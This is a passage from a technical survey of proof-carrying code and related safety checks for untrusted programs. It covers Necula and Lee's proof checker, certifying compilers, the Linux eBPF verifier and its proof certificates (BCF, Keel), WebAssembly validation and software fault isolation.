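The proof checker belongs to the trusted computing base, so it should be small. Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework (LF), a language in which checking a proof is the same as checking the types in a program. A type is a category such as "number" or "text", and a type checker rejects a program that passes text to a function that expects a number.

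For every formula P, LF has a type proof(P), and a value of that type is a proof of P. Each rule of logic is a function from proofs to proofs. For example, the rule that derives Q from "P implies Q" and P is a function that takes values of type proof(P implies Q) and proof(P) and returns a value of type proof(Q). In the resource-access example, P is "the tag is not zero" and Q is "the data word is writable". If a dishonest producer passes the function a proof of some other formula in place of P, the types don't match and the checker rejects the proof.

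Proofs often make temporary assumptions, which LF represents as function parameters. To prove "P implies Q", the producer writes a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A parameter has no meaning outside its function, so the producer can't assume P for one step and then rely on it in the rest of the proof.

A complete proof is one long expression. The checker computes its type and compares it with the type for the verification condition, without any search. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C code and validated the resource-access proof in 1.4 milliseconds. The package for that example, containing the code, proof and symbol table, was 340 bytes.

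The checker takes the logical rules as input, so a consumer can change the policy without changing the checker. In 1997 Necula reused the checker for machine code that extends programs written in ML, a strictly typed language. His policy for this code covered how ML lays out lists and pairs in memory.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small routines that the kernel runs on every incoming network packet to decide whether to deliver it to an application. The application supplies the filter, which the kernel doesn't trust. Their policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language, the readable form of machine code.

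| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Validation (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| 4 | TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

They ran these filters on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy university network and compared them with equivalent filters made safe in three other ways. The Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF) interprets a simple filter language and checks every memory access as it happens. Software fault isolation inserts instructions into machine code to keep its memory accesses within bounds. Modula-3 is a programming language whose safe subset prevents bad memory accesses, partly through checks at run time. The proof-carrying filters were about ten times as fast as BPF and about 25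 per cent faster than fault isolation. Necula later said they were twice as fast as the Modula-3 filters.

The 25 per cent gap with the fault-isolated filters best measures the time the proof itself saves. Necula and Lee made those filters by adding checks to the same hand-written code, so the checks account for the difference. They even relaxed the policy for these filters, letting them read past the end of the packet. The gap with BPF also includes the time spent interpreting a language, and the gap with Modula-3 includes the difference between compiled code and code that experts had tuned by hand.

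Validation takes time before the first packet arrives, so a proof saves time overall only if the filter processes enough packets. Filter 4 recovered its validation time after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. The recorded network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took only about half a minute.

Proofs that needed no human help took 5 to 10 seconds to produce. The theorem prover, which its developers admit was a toy, sometimes could not finish a proof until the programmer added a fact of arithmetic, such as that a number greater than zero is also at least zero. The consumer has to accept each such fact as an axiom, and a false axiom could let an unsafe program through.

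### What loops add

None of the four filters contains a loop. Because they only jump forward, they always finish, and the generator can process the code in a single backward pass. If an instruction can jump back, the condition before the loop and the condition at its end depend on each other.

The usual solution is a loop invariant, a formula that is true every time execution reaches the start of the loop. The generator then cuts the program at that point and asks for separate proofs that:

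- the invariant is true when execution first reaches the loop;
- if it is true at the start of one pass, then that pass is safe and the invariant is true again at the end;
- if it is true when the loop ends, then the rest of the program is safe.

A loop can add up the elements of an array a by using a counter i that starts at 0 and goes up by one until it reaches the array's length. If each element takes up four bytes, each pass reads address a + 4i. This read is safe if i is at least 0 and less than the length. The loop's test ensures that i is less than the length. The other condition, that i is at least 0, is an invariant because it is true at the start and adding one to i keeps it true.

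The producer supplies the invariants, but the consumer doesn't have to trust them, because if an invariant is false or too weak, at least one of the required formulas has no proof. Finding a working invariant is hard because it must be strong enough to make each pass through the loop safe, and if it holds before a pass, it must also hold afterward. Necula and Lee called this the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically. They tried one program with a loop, a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum for network packets, and had to write its invariant by hand. The package was 1,610 bytes and took 3.6 milliseconds to validate, and the routine ran twice as fast as the C version in the operating system.

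Invariants of this kind don't show that a loop ends. The safety theorem still holds if the machine keeps taking steps forever, so it isn't enough for a policy such as the converter's 60-second limit. In 1998, *Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code* added limits on resource use to the properties a proof could cover.

Proofs can also become very large even without loops. The branch rule includes the conditions of both paths, so if the paths meet again, the formula contains everything after the meeting point twice. Thirty such branches in a row could produce about a billion copies of whatever follows them. Necula and Lee hadn't run into this problem in their small examples, but they pointed out that extra invariants can prevent it by breaking the program into pieces with separate proofs.

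### Compilers that write the proofs

Few programmers would want to write invariants for machine code, but a compiler already has much of the information needed to write them. If the source language guarantees that programs use memory properly, the compiler only has to show that its translation preserves the guarantee. A certifying compiler does this by producing a proof along with the machine code.

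Necula and Lee's *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (1998) describes Touchstone, which compiles a safe subset of C. The array example above comes from their work. Touchstone found the invariant by detecting that the counter only increases, so it can't fall below its starting value. With the same reasoning, it could prove that the check a safe language normally makes before each array access would always succeed, so it removed the check. A separate theorem prover then had to prove the verification condition, which it could do automatically because the compiler had already relied on the same facts and the prover was at least as good at arithmetic.

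In tests on eight programs, including image filters, a sorting routine and a decompression algorithm, Touchstone's compiled code was on average about 10 per cent faster than the GNU C compiler's and about 12 per cent slower than that of DEC's C compiler. The C compilers had an advantage because they did not check array accesses. Touchstone removed every array check in six of the programs, though three of these needed a one-line hint from the programmer. In the other two, array positions depended on the contents of other data structures, so Touchstone had to leave checks in.

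In Touchstone, compiling took 72 per cent of the total time and proving took 22 per cent. The steps that a consumer would have to repeat, generating the formula and checking the proof, took about 3 per cent each. Bugs in the compiler or the prover don't endanger the consumer, since an unsafe translation has no valid proof. Failed proofs also helped with debugging during the three person-months it took to build the compiler. Of the compiler bugs found, the proofs missed only one.

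The proofs were on average two and a half times as large as the code, which added a lot to every download. The language also lacked function pointers (variables that refer to functions) and recursive data structures such as linked lists, so it could not express many ordinary C programs.

Cedilla Systems, a company where both men worked, then built Special J, a certifying compiler for Java. *A certifying compiler for Java* (Colby, Lee and colleagues, 2000) describes the compiler, which translates Java bytecode, the intermediate form in which developers distribute Java programs, into machine code for Intel processors. In *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java*, Colby, Lee and Necula (2000) reported that the proofs were 10 to 40 per cent of the size of the code, and hoped that a new encoding would reduce this to 5 to 10 per cent.

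Necula and Rahul developed that encoding. The producer supplies an "oracle", a string of bits, instead of writing out every step of the proof. The checker searches for the proof, and whenever more than one rule could apply, it reads the next bits to choose one, so it never has to try a wrong rule and go back. For compiled Java programs, the oracles averaged 12 per cent of the size of the code and a thirtieth of the size of earlier written-out proofs. Proof size was no longer a serious objection, at least for this kind of policy.

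### Removing the generator from the trusted base

The consumer of proof-carrying code has to trust the verification-condition generator, though not the producer, the compiler or the theorem prover. If the generator has a bug, the producer can give a valid proof of the wrong formula. The generator is a bigger risk than the five-page proof checker. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) reports that Cedilla's generator consisted of 23,000 lines of C. Ed Felten of Princeton University had found about one security-related bug per 3,000 lines in the first web browsers that ran Java. At that rate, the generator would have contained seven or eight such bugs, though the rate may not apply to a more carefully written program.

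Appel's solution was to do without the generator. The consumer instead describes the processor itself in higher-order logic, a system powerful enough to express most of modern mathematics. The description is a relation between the state of the machine before an instruction and its state afterwards. For an instruction that loads register i from address r(j) + c, the relation holds if:

- the new value of register i is m(r(j) + c);
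- the address r(j) + c is readable;
- all other registers and the memory are unchanged.

The second requirement is the safety policy. In the formal model of the machine, a state has no successor if its next instruction would load from a forbidden address, even though the real processor would carry on. Appel calls a state safe if every state reachable from it has a successor. A program is safe if starting it produces a safe state, wherever in memory the consumer loads it.

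The producer has to prove this statement directly. The rules that a generator would have applied, such as the one for stores, become lemmas that the producer must prove from the description of the processor, as do the rules of the compiler's type system. The producer can therefore introduce a new type system, with a proof that it works, and the consumer doesn't need to update anything.

The trusted code became much smaller. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) reports a total trusted computing base of under 2,700 lines. But the producer's task became far harder. According to *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, a Princeton University project history, the group began in 1999 and had all the pieces in place by 2005 for a compiler that translates Standard ML into code for Sun's SPARC processors. The work produced eight doctoral theses. The resulting proofs established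 that a program used memory safely, roughly the property that Touchstone's proofs had covered in 1998.

A less drastic way to deal with the generator is to keep it and prove it correct. Wildmoser, Nipkow and colleagues did this in *Prototyping Proof Carrying Code* using Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks each step. Their generator works for a range of languages and policies. They tried it on a simple assembly language with a policy that forbids arithmetic overflow, where a result is too large for the space that holds it. The consumer's side has to prove the generator correct only once, whereas Appel's design adds to the proof for every program or compiler.

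### Why the method did not spread

Producers had to create the proofs but gained little from them. A producer whose customers already accepted a digital signature had no reason to add a proof, and Necula and Lee conceded that signatures would probably be quicker to check and much quicker to create. Consumers could have changed this only by refusing code without proofs, which in the 1990s would have left them almost nothing to run.

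Automatic proofs also covered only the properties that a safe language already provides. For a policy about locks, files or secrets, people had to write invariants that no compiler could produce. In 1997, Necula thought it unlikely that proving programs after the fact would scale to realistic sizes, and he considered certifying compilers more promising. Those compilers produced proofs of type safety, meaning that a program never uses a value as if it had a different type.

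Java users could get type safety with less work, because a Java system checks the types in bytecode when it loads a program and needs no proof from the producer beyond the type information in the bytecode. Proof-carrying code mainly added speed, since the code arrived already compiled and optimised. This advantage shrank as Java systems became better at compiling bytecode on the user's own machine, though *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software* (Necula, 2001) still presented Java as one of the method's major applications. Colby and colleagues acknowledged that in 2000 Special J still lacked threads, which let a program do several things at once, and the ability to load new classes while running. Large Java programs commonly use both.

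A proof is useful only to a consumer who uses the same rules as the producer. Necula admitted that he had chosen his axioms for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly", adding more as he needed them. For programs that anyone might download, he wrote, every consumer would have to adopt the same logic. They would also have needed the same generator, or at least the same model of each processor. No such standard took hold. Operating systems still had to run filters from applications they didn't trust. Linux, which now runs a much more powerful version of BPF, analyses each program as it loads, without a proof from the producer.

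## Proof certificates in the Linux kernel

Today's Linux uses eBPF (extended BPF), which lets people add their own programs to a running kernel, for example to balance traffic between servers, block attacks or trace other software. These programs run inside the kernel, so one bad write could crash the machine or expose its passwords. Any sandbox confining an agent's other programs would fail too, because it relies on the kernel. Linux therefore accepts an eBPF program only if the verifier, an analyser inside the kernel, finds it safe.

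Producers usually write these programs in C and compile them to eBPF bytecode, simple instructions for a virtual processor with eleven registers. When someone loads the bytecode, the verifier checks that it uses memory safely and stops on every input. The kernel then translates the program into machine code and attaches it to an event, such as the arrival of a network packet.

### How the verifier follows a program

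The eBPF verifier works forwards from the first instruction and needs only the bytecode, whereas Necula and Lee's generator worked backwards through a program and relied on the producer to supply the proof. The verifier uses abstract interpretation, which runs the program on sets of possible values instead of single values.

For each register, the verifier keeps a pattern of known bits and four intervals of possible values. It keeps four because a program can treat the same bits as a signed or an unsigned number and can use all 64 of them or only the lower 32. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a register with the interval [2, 6] and the bit pattern 01x0, where x is an unknown bit. The pattern allows only 4 and 6, so the verifier can narrow the interval to [4, 6].

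Each instruction updates these sets. Adding 10 to a register in [2, 6] gives [12, 16]. If a register in [5, 15] reaches a branch that tests whether it is greater than 10, the verifier continues with [11, 15] on one path and [5, 10] on the other. It keeps following each path separately even where two paths meet again, as Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues explain in *Comparing the Precision of Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*. Many analysers merge their results at that point. Keeping paths separate preserves detail, but the number of paths can double at every branch. The verifier therefore skips a path if an earlier one already covered the same situation. It also rejects any program that would make it process more than a million instructions. *Taking BPF programs beyond one-million instructions* (Alden, 2025) connects this limit to the halting problem.

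At each memory access, the verifier compares the possible addresses with the memory that the program may use. This check is sound if each register's interval contains all the values the register can hold. An interval may also contain values that never occur, which can cause the verifier to reject a safe program.

### A safe program that the verifier rejects

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte buffer. The first call to a kernel function writes at most 800 bytes and returns the number written, u. If u is negative, which signals an error, the program stops. Otherwise it makes a second call, which starts at byte u and may write at most the remaining 800 − u bytes.

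| Quantity | True value | Verifier's interval |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the second record | u | [0, 800] |
| Its greatest length | 800 − u | [800, 800] − [0, 800] = [0, 800] |
| The furthest it can reach | u + (800 − u) = 800 | [0, 800] + [0, 800] = [0, 1600] |

The second record could reach byte 1,600 only if u were 800 and 0 at the same time. But the verifier tracks the start and the length as separate intervals, without any relation between them. It therefore concludes that the program might write past the end of the buffer and rejects it.

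Some analysers do track relations between registers, such as "the start plus the length is 800". These analysers are slower and need much more code, all of which would become part of the trusted computing base if they ran in the kernel.

False rejections waste a lot of programmers' time. A harmless change to the source or a different compiler setting can make the verifier reject a program it previously accepted, and the error message is often little help. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 235 rejections and found that the message reports where the verifier stopped, which may be far from where it lost the information it needed. Agents that write code have the same trouble. *BPF in the agentic era* (Alden, 2026) reports that Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF in Linux, has seen language models give up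 on a programming task only when the task was to write BPF code.

### The eBPF Certificate Framework

Hao Sun and Zhendong Su presented a remedy, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), at the SOSP conference on operating systems in 2025. BCF keeps the existing verifier and uses a proof only when one of its checks fails. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, a letter to the kernel's developers, describes how it works:

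1. The verifier goes back along the current path to find the instructions that affected the failed check.
2. It goes through those instructions again and records exact formulas instead of intervals.
3. It combines them into one formula, "the program takes this path, and the check fails".
4. The kernel pauses its analysis and sends the formula to a program outside the kernel. There a solver called cvc5 looks for values that make the formula true. If none exist, it writes a proof of that.
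5. The kernel checks the proof and resumes with the corrected interval.

If P is the condition for taking the path and C is the safety condition, the formula is "P and not C". A proof that no values can make this formula true is called a refutation, and it shows that C is true whenever the program takes the path. As in Necula and Lee's scheme, the consumer computes the formula itself.

In the buffer example, let o be the start of the second record as the kernel computes it and t = o + (800 − u) the furthest byte it can reach. The formula is then "u is between 0 and 800, and t is greater than 800". Its refutation has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes:

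| Steps | What they establish |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 800 is not less than 800, and u + (800 − u) = 800 |
| 3–22 | o = u, after removing conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers |
| 23–24 | t = 800 |
| 25–29 | "t is greater than 800" is false |
| 30–31 | if the formula were true, t would be greater than 800 |
| 32 | contradiction |

BCF can also prove that a path is impossible. In Sun's example, a program copies the sign bit of a random number into every bit of a register, which gives 0 or −1, and then applies a bitwise AND with −134. The register must hold 0 or −134, but the verifier tracks each bit separately and so also allows −136. It follows a branch that requires −136, finds an error there and rejects the program. The proof that this branch is impossible has 715 steps and occupies 17,244 bytes.

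Finding a refutation is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, but checking one takes a single pass through its steps. The solver has more than 500,000 lines of code and the checker about 5,000. In Sun's tests, proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took about three seconds to check. With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected.

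The 79 per cent success rate was measured on an unusual collection. To find false rejections, Sun compiled the same programs with different compiler settings, which produced 1,588 files. He cut these to 512 by removing any that led the verifier through the same analysis as another file. Starovoitov (2025) replied that many of the failures were alike, and Sun agreed that his method had limited their variety. Some of the listed rejections also had causes other than a loose interval, such as a program being too large.

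Still, BCF avoids two problems that held back proof-carrying code in the 1990s: producers lacked an incentive to supply proofs, and there were no common rules. The Linux kernel already rejects some programs, which gives their producers a strong reason to supply proofs. Every Linux machine also runs the same kernel project's verifier, so that project can set the rules.

### Making the certificates in advance

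BCF needs a solver on the machine that loads the program, and the kernel has to wait for the solver's result. Proof-Carrying BPF, which Cai and Nagarakatte presented in 2026, is closer to the original method because it moves this work to the producer. The compiler runs a copy of the verifier, finds the checks that will fail, obtains a refutation for each and stores the refutations in the program's file. The kernel can then check them without calling a solver.

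The drawback is that the copy has to match the consumer's verifier. A certificate refutes one specific formula, and developers change the verifier with every kernel release. If a newer verifier forms a different formula at the same point, the old certificate won't match and the kernel will reject a program that an earlier release accepted. BCF avoids this problem by requesting each proof while the program loads.

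Other researchers have tried to replace the verifier's analysis altogether. In 2021, Nelson, Wang and Torlak proposed in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible in-kernel verifiers* that the kernel only check proofs. Cai and colleagues report that the proofs were very large and that the project ended.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a new prototype from the Technical University of Munich. Its certificates contain loop invariants and pointer bounds, and its checker accepts only a short list of reasoning steps specific to eBPF. The checker confirms a supplied loop invariant once, whereas the existing verifier may have to step through the loop many times. So far the prototype handles only some eBPF programs, though early tests suggest that it does particularly well on large ones. Fink identifies the safety policy as a central difficulty, because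 it has to cover every kernel function that a program may call, and those functions keep changing. BCF and Proof-Carrying BPF leave that work to the existing verifier.

### Thirteen bugs in the proof checker

BCF moves the hard reasoning out of the kernel, but safety then depends on the checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker while writing an exact mathematical description of what it should do.

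| Class | Bugs | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked steps | 1 | The checker accepted a conclusion without testing it |
| Unsound rules | 6 | A rule allowed conclusions that don't always follow |
| Missing checks | 4 | The checker didn't test a rule's inputs properly |
| Memory errors | 2 | The checker used memory incorrectly |

A single unsound rule can defeat the scheme, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a false statement. An attacker who can derive one false statement can then "refute" any formula, including one that describes a real danger. Cai and colleagues built a forged certificate that does this in only 13 steps. When they tested forged certificates on a running kernel, BCF's checker accepted them. An attacker could therefore get an unsafe program past a failed safety check.

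Sun had tested the checker with tools that detect memory errors, and they reported none. But his tests used proofs from cvc5, a solver that wouldn't normally produce the strange inputs an attacker would. The unchecked steps were common even in ordinary proofs, making up 7.2 per cent of the proof steps for the programs in BCF's own evaluation, including one in the 33-step proof about the buffer. The conclusions of those steps seem to have been correct, because a sound checker later accepted the same programs.

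The danger a faulty proof checker poses to an agent depends partly on who supplies the certificate. Sun's patches enable BCF only for privileged users, and a solver on the user's own machine produces the proof. If the certificate is instead shipped in the program's file, a malicious producer can include a forged one, and an agent with permission to load eBPF programs might pass it to the kernel.

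### What Keel proves

Cai and colleagues wrote Keel to replace BCF's checker. Keel accepts certificates in the same format but comes with its own proofs, which they wrote in Lean, a programming language whose compiler also checks mathematical proofs.

Cai and colleagues began with a version of the checker in Lean and proved that if it accepts a refutation of a formula, no values can make that formula true. They showed that every step in an accepted certificate is a consequence of the formula, meaning that it is true whenever the formula is. This holds for the step that assumes the formula, since every formula is a consequence of itself. For the other steps, they proved that each of the checker's 50 rules, applied to consequences, produces another consequence. The last step is the statement "false", so any values that made the formula true would also make "false" true, which is impossible.

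One of the 50 rules uses a table of 164 equations to replace an expression with an equivalent one. Each equation has its own proof in Lean. The failure of one such proof helped reveal BCF's unsound rules. Cai and colleagues added 13 more equations to test how easily others could extend the table. The additions took 633 lines of Lean in total, and the table was the only part of the C code that changed.

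Lean programs need supporting software that the kernel can't include, so the checker that runs there is about 6,600 lines of C. Cai and colleagues proved that the C version accepts a certificate only if the Lean version does. They also proved that it never uses memory incorrectly and always frees the memory it allocates, even when a further allocation fails.

An attacker could still use a sound checker against the machine if a small certificate could keep it running for hours. Keel therefore starts with a time budget and a memory budget, both proportional to the size of its input. It subtracts from them before any operation whose time or memory use depends on the input, and rejects the certificate if either budget runs out. Cai and colleagues proved that no input can bypass these budgets, so time and memory use grow at most linearly with input size. A valid certificate could in principle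 exhaust a budget, but none did in their tests.

The proof that the two versions agree is 52,398 lines long, and the proof about time and memory is another 12,863. Together they come to roughly ten lines of proof per line of C. AI coding tools helped write the proofs under the researchers' direction, and Lean checked them.

The verified checker, Keel, is also faster than BCF's. On the 1,588 files from Sun's collection, the two checkers reached the same verdicts, accepting 1,226 and rejecting 362, but BCF's took 1.3 times as long in total. Most certificates are small and take 12 or 13 millionths of a second with either checker. On the slowest 1.4 per cent, Keel took a median of 55 millionths of a second, half as long as BCF's checker. Keel stores each expression only once, so it can compare two expressions by comparing their positions in a list. It uses slightly more memory, typically peaking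 at 13 kilobytes against 10. The developers made these measurements themselves, on a single server, but the code is public. They also ran Keel on 64 million altered certificates without a crash.

Keel still relies on several things that its proofs don't cover, including the C compiler, the description of how kernel functions behave, a 268-line program that prints the checker as C code, and Lean's own proof checker. The largest is the eBPF verifier, which forms the formula that Keel checks and could leave a danger out of it.

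### Soundness bugs in the verifier

In 2021 the verifier had about 10,000 lines of code, by Nelson and colleagues' count, and was still growing. Shachnai and colleagues cite many vulnerabilities caused by errors in its logic, and several published attacks on it. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes three ways unsafe programs can pass the verifier. It may analyze an instruction incorrectly, skip a path because it wrongly treats it as equivalent to an earlier one, or fail to enforce a rule of another part of the kernel. Frequent changes make all three more likely.

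Even the rule for a single instruction is easy to get wrong. Shachnai and colleagues give the example of bitwise AND, which produces a number with a 1 bit wherever both inputs have one. If the first input is between 142 and 145 and the second is between 13 and 15, the possible results are 0, 1, 12, 13, 14 and 15. But a programmer might compute only the four results for the ends of the two intervals and conclude that the result is between 1 and 14. A verifier with this rule would let a program use the result as a position in a 15-element array, whose positions run from 0 to 14, even though the result could be 15.

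Agni, a tool from Rutgers University, looks for errors in how the eBPF verifier computes the set of possible results for each operation. It translates the verifier's C code for the operation into logic and uses a solver to check that the computed set always contains every possible result. If the solver finds a counterexample, Agni tries to build an eBPF program that triggers the error. Kernel developers have fixed unsound operations with its help, and Cai and colleagues report that it is now part of the automatic tests for changes to the verifier. Vishwanathan and colleagues state that Agni's proofs cover arithmetic and branch instructions in kernels up to a test version of Linux 7.1.

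This is strong evidence about how the verifier tracks values, but Agni doesn't establish that the verifier skips paths correctly or enforces every other kernel rule. Its proofs also missed a fault that lasted more than three years. Suppose the known bits show that a register holds exactly 15, while its interval is still [0, 15]. At a branch that requires 10 or less, an older verifier checked only the interval and followed the branch. It narrowed the interval to [0, 10], then used the known bits to raise the lower end, which produced the impossible interval [15, 10]. It then reset the interval to all possible numbers and kept checking the path, when it should have abandoned it. As a result, it could reject the program for an error in code that would never run.

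Agni's soundness condition requires each set to contain every value that can occur on a path. No value can occur on an impossible path, so any set meets the condition there. The fault didn't make accepted programs unsafe, but false rejections can cause outages. After a reboot, the verifier refused valid programs from Cilium, a tool that manages network traffic, and an entire cluster of machines lost its connections. Vishwanathan and colleagues developed a test for contradictions between the intervals and the known bits. It added about 1.5 per cent to the verifier's running time, and Linux has adopted its central routine.

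### Whether Linux has adopted certificates

Linux's maintainers don't appear to have merged the certificate patches. Sun posted them in November 2025 as a request for comments, an early stage for discussing a design. Starovoitov opened his reply with "This is not a review yet" and asked what kinds of program the existing verifier couldn't handle. A year later, Cai and colleagues still had to add BCF's patches to a test version of Linux 6.19 themselves, although kernel development had by then reached at least version 7.1.

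Alden reported that, at a developers' meeting in 2026, Starovoitov insisted that the verifier must stay in the kernel because the kernel can't trust anything outside it. Certificates are compatible with that, since the kernel checks them itself. But Starovoitov wants to reduce false rejections in other ways. He wants producers to write eBPF programs in Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors, and the verifier to insert run-time checks where its analysis can't show that a program is safe.

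For the 800-byte buffer, a run-time check would compare the end of the second record with 800 just before the write. This would add a few instructions to every run of the program but would need no solver, certificate or 5,000-line checker. A certificate avoids those instructions and also shows, before the program starts, that the check could never fail. For most programs, kernel developers may reasonably decide that these benefits don't justify another large piece of trusted code.

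## Typed bytecode, WebAssembly and software fault isolation

A producer can deliver code in a restricted format that makes it easy to check without a separate proof. A short program can then confirm in one pass that the code stays within its bounds, so the consumer needs no solver or theorem prover. But the consumer has to accept a fairly basic policy, because the format fixes what the check can establish.

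### Java bytecode and stack maps

Java bytecode is the oldest such format in wide use. Its instructions take inputs from a stack and put results back on it, and can also store values in numbered local variables. Before running a program, a Java system verifies that every instruction will receive values of the right types. Without this check, a program could use a number as a reference to an object and access memory that doesn't belong to it.

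Verification gets harder where two paths meet. Suppose the invoice converter stores either a PdfInvoice or a ScannedInvoice in local variable 1, depending on a test, and both paths continue at the same instruction. Java's first verifier had to work out a type that covers both, such as Invoice. A loop could return to its start with a different type in the variable, so the verifier repeated the analysis until the types stopped changing.

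A stack map makes this repetition unnecessary. For each place where a jump can land, the compiler records the types of the variables and stack values there, such as "variable 1 holds an Invoice, and the stack is empty". The verifier then goes through the code once and checks that every path to that place matches the record. The map is a small certificate that the consumer doesn't have to trust, because a false entry makes the check fail, just as a false loop invariant does in proof-carrying code. Eva and Kristoffer Rose proposed the idea in 1998 for devices with little memory. Java adopted stack maps in 2006, and since 2011 it has required them in newly compiled code that contains jumps.

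Verified bytecode can still break the owner's policy, since a well-typed Java program can open any file its user's account can. For many years Java offered a Security Manager that checked such requests at run time, but Java's developers permanently disabled it in 2025.

### Typed assembly language

The compiler that turns verified bytecode into machine code remains in the trusted computing base. Typed assembly language, which Greg Morrisett and colleagues presented in 1998, takes it out by attaching types to the machine code itself. Every place where a jump can land carries a list of the types that the registers must have on arrival. A routine that adds up an array might begin with this list:

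| Register | Required type |
|---|---|
| r1 | an array of integers |
| r2 | an integer (the total so far) |
| r3 | the address of code that expects an integer in r2 |

The last row describes the return address, where execution continues after the routine. The checker starts from the list and updates the types after each instruction. At each jump, it compares the current types with the list at the destination. If a compiler bug makes the code overwrite r3 with an ordinary integer, the final jump through r3 fails the check and the consumer rejects the code.

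The producer ships only these lists, so it doesn't have to write proofs, and the checker doesn't have to search. But a type system is much less expressive than the logic that Necula and Lee used. A basic type system can't express the rule in their kernel example that a word is writable only if its tag is not zero. Morrisett's group built a version for Intel processors, with a compiler for a safe dialect of C, but software producers did not adopt it.

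### Type-checking a WebAssembly function

WebAssembly is a bytecode that the major browser makers released in 2017 so that web pages could run programs written in languages such as C and Rust. Many servers now run it too. A program arrives as a module with its own linear memory, an array of bytes numbered from 0.

The *Instructions* chapter of the official WebAssembly specification gives each instruction a type that lists what it removes from the stack and what it puts back. For example, i32.add has the type [i32 i32] → [i32] because it takes two 32-bit integers and leaves one. The function below receives an address and returns the number stored eight bytes after it. Its declared type is [i32] → [i32].

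| Instruction | Purpose | Type | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| local.get 0 | fetch the function's input | [] → [i32] | i32 |
| i32.const 8 | supply the number 8 | [] → [i32] | i32 i32 |
| i32.add | add the two numbers | [i32 i32] → [i32] | i32 |
| i32.load | read memory at that address | [i32] → [i32] | i32 |

The validator begins with an empty stack and applies each instruction's type in order. The function is valid because the stack ends with one i32, as the function's type requires. If the producer leaves out the second instruction, i32.add has only one operand and the validator rejects the function. It also rejects the function if the 8 is a floating-point number.

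Jumps don't complicate this much, because the W3C's WebAssembly specification lets a branch target only a block or loop that encloses it. Each block declares the types of the values it takes from the stack and leaves on it, and a local variable keeps one type throughout the function. The validator can therefore finish in a single pass without a stack map.

The validator rejects some harmless programs, as does every sound checker that always gives an answer. For example, a function might stop with an error at its first instruction and then contain an i32.add whose second input is a 64-bit integer. The addition can never run, but the function is still invalid under WebAssembly's rules because no choice of types fits the sequence.

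### What a valid module can and can't do

Validation doesn't check address values. The i32.load in the table accepts any 32-bit integer, including one far beyond the end of the module's memory. The engine, the program that runs the module, has to catch such accesses. It can compare each address with the memory's size, or leave a large unused region after the memory so that the processor stops any access past the end. Either way, the access causes a trap, which ends the module's execution and reports the error to the host.

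With these run-time checks in place, WebAssembly's *type soundness* means that a valid program reads and writes only its own variables, tables and linear memories. One module can't access another's components unless the modules explicitly import or export them. A module also can't read or change return addresses, because it has no access to the stack of function calls. In an ordinary C program, an attacker who writes past the end of an array may be able to overwrite a return address and so choose what runs next.

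Arrays can still overflow inside the linear memory, because the engine treats that memory as one long row of bytes and doesn't track where each C array starts and ends. If the converter's PDF library has such a bug, a malicious invoice could overwrite the next supplier's account number. It could also overwrite text that the programmer meant to be constant, since no part of a linear memory is read-only. If the converter stores the number of the function it calls next in that memory, the invoice might even make it call the wrong function, because the engine checks only that the function exists and has the expected type.

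A module with no imports can compute but can't open a file or a connection. The host gives it those abilities by supplying functions to import, which makes WebAssembly a good fit for the converter's policy. If the host supplies no function for opening connections or starting programs, the converter can do neither, provided the engine works. The file rules depend on the host's own code. An imported function that opens a file takes a few integers that locate the file's name in memory, and the validator checks only that they are integers. If the host opens whatever file the name refers to, a valid module can read the owner's passwords. The 60-second limit also needs a timer in the host, because valid modules can loop forever.

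### Forcing addresses into a sandbox

Software fault isolation applies a similar restriction directly to machine code. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) introduced it for programs that load extensions from other suppliers, such as a database with add-on data types. Running the extension in a separate process would also protect the database, but each call would be slow. On one test machine, a round trip to another process took about 205 microseconds, while a call into the sandbox took 1.1 microseconds.

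The method gives the extension a region of memory whose addresses all start with the same bits. Before each write that might go astray, it adds two instructions that force the address into the region. Suppose the region starts at 0x40000000 and the mask is 0x00FFFFFF. (The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number, in which each digit represents four bits.) If the program tries to write to 0x7F123456, the address changes as follows:

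| Step | Address |
|---|---|
| The program's own address | 0x7F123456 |
| After a bitwise AND with the mask, which clears the first two digits | 0x00123456 |
| After a bitwise OR with the base, which fills in the region's first digits | 0x40123456 |

The write lands at 0x40123456, inside the region. An address that was already inside is unchanged, so a correct program behaves as before. A faulty program writes to the wrong place and keeps running, possibly corrupting its own data without warning. Wahbe and colleagues also describe a version that checks the address's first digits and stops the program if they are wrong. It helps find bugs but takes four instructions instead of two.

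### Why jumps need the same treatment

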